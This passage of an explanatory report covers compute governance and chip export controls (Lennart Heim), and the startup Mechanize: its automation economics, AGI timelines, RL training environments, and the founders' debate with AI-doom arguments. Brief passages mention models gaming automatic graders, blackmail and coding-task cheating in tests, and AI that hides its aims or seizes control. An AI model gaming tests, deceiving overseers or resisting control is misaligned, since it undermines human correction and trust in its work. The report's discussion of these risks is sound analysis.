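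Heim made a similar case about China in a 2025 essay for RAND. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, and people to wrongly conclude that export controls had failed. He thought America's real advantage was its much larger total stock of compute, which lets its companies serve more users and run more AI agents and experiments. His forecast about the models was somewhat early. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. His point about chips has held up better. June 2026 testimony in favor of keeping the controls, published by the Hudson Institute, included estimates that Huawei would supply the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 top-end Nvidia chips that year, against about 6.9 million from the United States. The estimates came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, but even a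 large error would leave a wide gap.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend chip controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Framework. The framework gave 18 close allies nearly free access to chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept the existing bans on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim argued in a published analysis that the framework was needed and that China could not easily supply the countries that faced caps. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the framework.

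Electricity could also affect where the chips end up. In January 2025, Heim and his RAND colleagues Konstantin Pilz and Yusuf Mahmood projected that AI data centres would need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027 if the supply of chips kept growing exponentially. California's total generating capacity in 2022 was 86 gigawatts. They thought a single training run could need 1 gigawatt in one place by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030. If American companies couldn't get that much power at home, they might build abroad, where the US government would have less control and models might be easier to steal. Epoch has published similar projections, with the largest training runs using 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, but it did not present them as a reason to keep data centres in the United States.

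In December 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its rules on selling Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and officials now approve exports to China case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on selling chips to third-party data centres abroad and added licence requirements for five more countries, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The new rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, Wang (2026) wrote in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*.

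These efforts to close gaps suggest that chips are harder to withhold than the argument for compute governance implies. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Some Chinese companies may not have needed to smuggle chips. US officials feared that these companies had bought banned chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026).

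Controls also give China a reason to build its own chips, and CSET's *China Seeks A.I. Independence, Weakening Trump's Leverage* (2026) noted that Huawei and DeepSeek are developing alternatives to American chips. The controls still have some effect despite smuggling, since smugglers have to pay more and can't easily supply a huge data centre. But this only shows that controls can slow China down, which is less than proponents sometimes promise.

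### Differences from Epoch and influence on governments

Heim and Epoch use many of the same numbers, some of which he helped produce. But Heim has recommended chip registries, compute thresholds and identity checks on cloud customers, while Epoch makes no policy recommendations. Much of his work at RAND also assumes that the US should keep its lead over China, a position Epoch as an institute does not take.

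Heim also seems more pessimistic about AI's risks than Sevilla was in April 2025. In an introduction to compute governance that he last substantially updated in 2023, Heim wrote that capable AI systems may be hard to control, that malicious people could use them to devastating effect, and that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. The comparison is rough because their statements are well over a year apart and neither man gave a probability.

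It is harder to establish how much governments have used Heim's work. He and Koessler found that the American and European thresholds largely matched their recommendations, but Biden had signed his order in October 2023 and EU negotiators had agreed on their law that December, months before the paper came out. Earlier advice from Heim or his colleagues may have influenced them, but there is no public record that it did. The best evidence of direct use is Epoch's contracts with British and EU bodies.

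With GovAI colleagues, Heim also sent submissions to the US government on AI policy and to a British review of the country's computing needs. The British submission stressed the risks of AI computing. After the review was finished, GovAI responded again, welcoming it but calling it a "significant missed opportunity" because it did not address how to make sure people use compute responsibly.

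## Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett at Mechanize: automating all work

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett studied the same trends as Heim, who wanted governments to keep track of the computing power behind advanced AI. The three instead started a company to help AI take over people's jobs sooner, although Erdil thought even remote work would probably take about 20 years to automate.

### Where the value of AI will come from

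In early 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of the value would come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy. Many leaders of AI companies instead expect AI to change the world mainly by speeding up research, like the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described.

American output per hour of work grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett credited private and public research with about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, and extra machinery and other capital with about half. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. From this they reasoned that automating the work the economy spends the most on would create the most economic value.

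These figures may understate the value of research, because its benefits spread far beyond the firm that paid for it. Erdil and Barnett replied that even if research caused all productivity growth, spending 1% more on it would raise output by only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for 1% more labour.

AI research might be a special case, though. If AI could improve its own algorithms, the same chips could run more AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. Erdil and Barnett doubted that this loop would get far, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need compute. How far it gets depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose the two inputs matter equally at the start and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is below 1, even unlimited thinking can speed research up only so much:

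maximum speed-up = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

Erdil and Barnett cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would give a limit of about fivefold. An elasticity of 1 or above would give no limit. They admitted that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so the manufacturing figure is a weak guide.

They also expected research jobs to be hard to automate. They judged that only 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists do needed abstract reasoning alone. But medical scientists handle toxic materials and tissue samples, and AI researchers mostly don't, so the example is weakest as evidence about AI research, which is the kind of research most important to the argument.

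Some readers objected that Erdil's picture left out AIs far faster and smarter than any person. In the online discussion of the essay, one of its two authors answered a similar challenge by saying that AI would eventually match or exceed people at virtually everything, but that most of the value wouldn't necessarily come from research. That is true, but it leaves open how much faster research would go.

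### How soon

The three did not all agree on when AGI would arrive. In March 2025, Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines* paired Erdil, who had some of the longest timelines at the institute, with Barnett, who had some of the shortest.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years |
| Erdil | March 2025 | US economic growth above 5% a year | 30 to 35 years |
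| Barnett | March 2025 | US economic growth above 5% a year | 10 to 15 years |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 20 years |

The 2023 figure comes from *AI Timelines*, a discussion in which Daniel Kokotajlo gave four years for the same event. The March figures are less certain because they come from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which an AI system generated. According to the summary, Erdil had shortened his timelines partly because AI's mathematical ability and AI companies' revenues had grown faster than he expected.

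In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), published nine days after Mechanize's launch, Erdil explained how he reached his estimate of 20 years. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work that could be done remotely, and that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. But he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after the dotcom boom, and gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance. He saw only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would surge to ten times its usual speed in the next decade without much more computing power.

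Since then AI has advanced very quickly at work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software engineering projects. Its author puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, nearly double the previous estimate. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites two surveys of Anthropic's staff, taken seven months apart, in which the reported coding speedup from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times, although employees probably overestimate this.

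Messier work is still a problem. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin called the gap between clean and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked whether AI could automate AI research and answered "Not yet".

Erdil expected a gap like this, so the evidence doesn't refute him. It fits less well with his and Barnett's prediction that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. AI research, which is mostly done on computers, may well be automated first.

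It is unclear whether Erdil still holds to his 20-year forecast. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks forecasts up to April 2026, lists Besiroglu and Erdil last of 15 forecasters, who appear to be ordered from earliest forecast to latest.

### What Mechanize sells

The case for Mechanize is roughly that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, so AI that could do their jobs would be enormously valuable. On this view, current models can't do those jobs because they fail at long, messy work, and realistic training tasks would fix that. The case also includes the claims that automating work sooner would help people alive today, that the risk of AI takeover is small, and that somebody will build the technology anyway.

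The wage figures in the launch announcement by Barnett and colleagues show how much work there is to automate, but not what a seller of AI would earn. Erdil estimates that only about a third of the $60 trillion pays for work that could be done remotely, and much of the rest would need robots. Competition between AI companies would also push down the price of the work. The founders answer that cheap labour would set off explosive growth and raise living standards, which is a good reply about the gains to society but a less good one for an investor.

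In its announcement, Mechanize said that current models are unreliable, struggle with long contexts and cannot carry out long-term plans. The company's remedy is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated task with an automatic grader whose scores help train a model. Mechanize sells these environments to the leading AI companies and does not train models itself.

For example, a model might have to add a password reset to a shopping website. The prompt specifies an emailed link that works once and expires after an hour. The model gets a copy of the site's codebase, which it can read, edit and run. When it finishes, a separate program runs hidden tests to check that the link works, that it fails on second use and after 61 minutes, and that customers can still check out. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests have to stay hidden, or the model could write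 code that passes them without working properly.

The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the steps in its better attempts more likely. A common method weights each attempt by its score minus the average score. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Partial credit can help with tasks that are too hard, but a supplier still has to keep making harder tasks as models improve.

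It is much less obvious how to grade a job when nobody can write the tests. The announcement promised to cover tasks "that lack clear criteria for success", but the company began with software engineering, where such criteria are unusually easy to find. Even its more ambitious test from May 2026, GBA Eval, is about software. It gives a coding agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, a program that runs Game Boy Advance games, according to Ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mechanize says software is only its current focus. It may be right that skills learned there will carry over to management or sales, but progress on easily checked software doesn't show that they will. Training with an automatic grader can also teach a model to aim for a high score instead of doing the job well, as Apollo's work on reward-seeking suggests.

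### Whether to go faster

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that full automation is desirable as well as inevitable. Besides material abundance, they hoped it would bring cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. Sevilla had given a similar reason for wanting faster progress.

People who live on wages have reason to worry. Owners of land and capital currently need workers, which gives workers some power, but the owners may no longer need them once AI does the work. The founders thought the benefits of automating every job would probably far exceed the costs, but they did not explain how people without wages would get a share. Until someone explains this, the promise of abundance covers only the total and leaves open how much most people would receive.

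In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI alien preferences, and that it would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers almost no evidence for this. To them, its examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail in a test or cheating on coding tasks, look human rather than alien. They also rejected its comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution shapes a brain only through the genome, while training adjusts every parameter of a model directly, so they expected models to turn out much closer to what their developers trained for.

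The founders thought developers could make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong. Critics answer that this works only while people can still correct the AI. In their view, the first system able to win a fight for control would allow no second attempt, and a model that hid its aims could pass every earlier check. The founders saw no sharp threshold between AIs that people can correct and AIs that they can't. They compared future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either, and expected a long period in between when people would notice problems and fix them.

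That is a good argument against a sudden jump in power, though it assumes that the problems will be visible. Rebutting a book that predicts near-certain extinction also doesn't show that the risk is small. In a separate online discussion, Barnett put the chance of doom this century, without a global pause, at under 20%. That is far below the figures he was disputing, but it could still be a very large risk.

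The founders use historical examples to support their argument from inevitability. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders concluded that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. They conceded that countries have restricted nuclear power, but argued that they could do so only because other fuels could replace it, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them.

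Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejected this as determinism and argued that people can influence which technologies come first. The nuclear example partly supports him, since only nine countries have the weapons though many more could build them. The founders accepted that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. Their critics need to show little more than that, because a delay could give safety research time to catch up. If AI is coming anyway, Mechanize mainly affects when it comes, and the two sides disagree about that timing.

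### The quarrel over the departure

When the three announced Mechanize, people concerned about AI safety were angry. Critics said money meant for safety had trained people who were now speeding up AI. Some treated Epoch as a safety organisation and saw its public well-wishes to the founders as a quiet endorsement. Defenders answered that Epoch had set out to understand AI, not to campaign for safety, and that the founders, especially Barnett, had long been open about their doubts.

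Part of the complaint about money is well documented, since Epoch's main funder also supports a lot of AI safety work. In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its costs until September 2025, and it was still recruiting on a forum popular with safety donors in December 2024. Mechanize's backers were private investors, including former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison of Stripe and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

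The suggestions of wrongdoing are much weaker. One critic asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised them, but stressed that this was a question, not an accusation. Another wondered whether Mechanize ought to pay for Epoch's benchmarks. Neither showed that the founders had broken a promise or that the company was using Epoch's work improperly. The funder had paid for research and forecasts, and Epoch had produced them. Donors can still reasonably regret helping to build the founders' expertise and reputation, but that doesn't mean they were deceived.

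One of Mechanize's investors joined the argument, saying that "geniuses in a data center" were more worrying than economically useful AI. Someone later asked how that view fit with Mechanize's business of selling RL environments, which seem useful for building both. The question is fair because better coding models also speed up AI research.

The founders largely agreed with Sevilla about AI takeover and the pace of AI, and differed mainly in choosing to build the technology. Sevilla told critics that he had stayed at Epoch, despite chances to join major AI companies, because he thought its work did more good. He also worried about gradual disempowerment, which the founders hardly discuss in their essays on inevitability and doom.

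### The Google deal

In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, Ifeng reported. On 5 August, Business Insider first reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four people familiar with the talks. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* reported that Google would hire some of the staff and get a non-exclusive licence to the technology, and that both companies declined to comment. Google's coding agents had a weaker reputation than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

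Business Insider reported on 11 September that Google had completed the hiring. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese account of that story, cites Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile, which shows him at Google DeepMind since August. More than a dozen Mechanize engineers reportedly joined Google too, mostly to work on mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training run and its final tuning. The March 2026 list that names Besiroglu as Mechanize's chief executive is therefore out of date. Guive Assadi now runs the company, which remains independent and expects to continue its other business.

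Sina also says the financial terms are now public, but the only price it gives is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks, so what Google paid is uncertain. Such deals let a large company get people and technology without the antitrust review that a full takeover would bring.

Besiroglu now works for Demis Hassabis, whom Erdil and Barnett had criticised, along with others, for emphasising research in their 2025 essay. It is less clear where Erdil and Barnett work now. Sina says Mechanize has lost its founding team, which suggests that they have left too, but it names only Besiroglu.
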